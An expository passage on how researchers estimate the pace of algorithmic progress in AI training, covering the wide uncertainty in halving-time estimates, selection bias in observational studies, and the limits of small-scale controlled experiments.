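A small uncertainty in an annual rate compounds into a very large one over a decade. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the total gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 could be anywhere from about 200-fold to 3 million-fold. The conference version has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, and halving every two months for nine years would mean a gain of about 10^16. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be skeptical of the fastest rates.

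The main problem is a shortage of data. Ho and colleagues could use only about 60% of the more than 400 models they collected, because papers often omit details such as the number of parameters. Developers also tended to adopt better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. For newer models, outsiders often don't know the training compute.

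A simpler method is to find models of equal capability and plot how much compute each one used, but the result depends on a handful of data points. In an extreme case from the Epoch AI review, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a monthly trend, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year, but the gap probably reflects differences between the two companies more than the pace of progress.

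*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates how much capability rises each year for a fixed amount of training compute. Its direct estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. It has too few starting models at different scales to check whether algorithms help large models more than small ones.

The result also depends on the accuracy target. Using Hernandez and Brown's threshold method, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) finds that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on an image test and every 0.67 months for 88%. Even the figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training is considered finished. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and that counting only those passes would reduce the figure to 30.

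Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection to the 2024 study. The study's equations assume that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. But some developers are ahead of others, and a developer's skill probably affects how much data and compute it chooses to use. The statistical model has no measure of skill, so its estimates of the effects of scale and time include some of the effect of skill.

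The bias could go either way. If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, studies will attribute too much to scale and underestimate progress. If a developer with good algorithms sees no need for a huge dataset, they will overestimate it. Whitfill simulated both cases, with data efficiency improving at a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between developers' skill and dataset size lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of the bias depends on how much the simulated developers differ.

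Systems engineering could plausibly cause such a correlation. A developer with good engineers gets more FLOP from the same budget, and may well have good researchers too. This would lower the estimate of algorithmic progress, though nobody has measured by how much.

Some evidence suggests that the bias runs the other way. In controlled experiments, the part of the loss due to limited data falls as the 0.37 power of dataset size, compared with a power of about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. If the experiments are right and selection explains the whole difference, the study overstates progress in data efficiency about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons.

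The correction divides a rate of exponential growth by nine, so it reduces a long-run total by much more than a factor of nine. Applying it to all of the estimated progress would reduce 22,000 to about 3, though Whitfill does not go that far.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses both the algorithm and the compute, but so far they have been small. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s. According to the Epoch AI review, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Projecting their results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude.

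A small error in slope greatly changes the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of 3,360.

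The method's results also depend on the choice of baseline, a problem that larger experiments wouldn't remove. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger each year but otherwise stay the same. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but remains a constant two times that of an ordinary Transformer.

Subtracting these estimates from total progress therefore can't show how much systems engineering contributed. The central estimate of GPT-4's slowdown is a factor of 17, or about 1.8 times a year over the five years from mid-2017 to mid-2022. The interval in the Epoch AI review spans a factor of 25 for a single year, so a contribution of 1.8 times a year wouldn't noticeably change the estimate.
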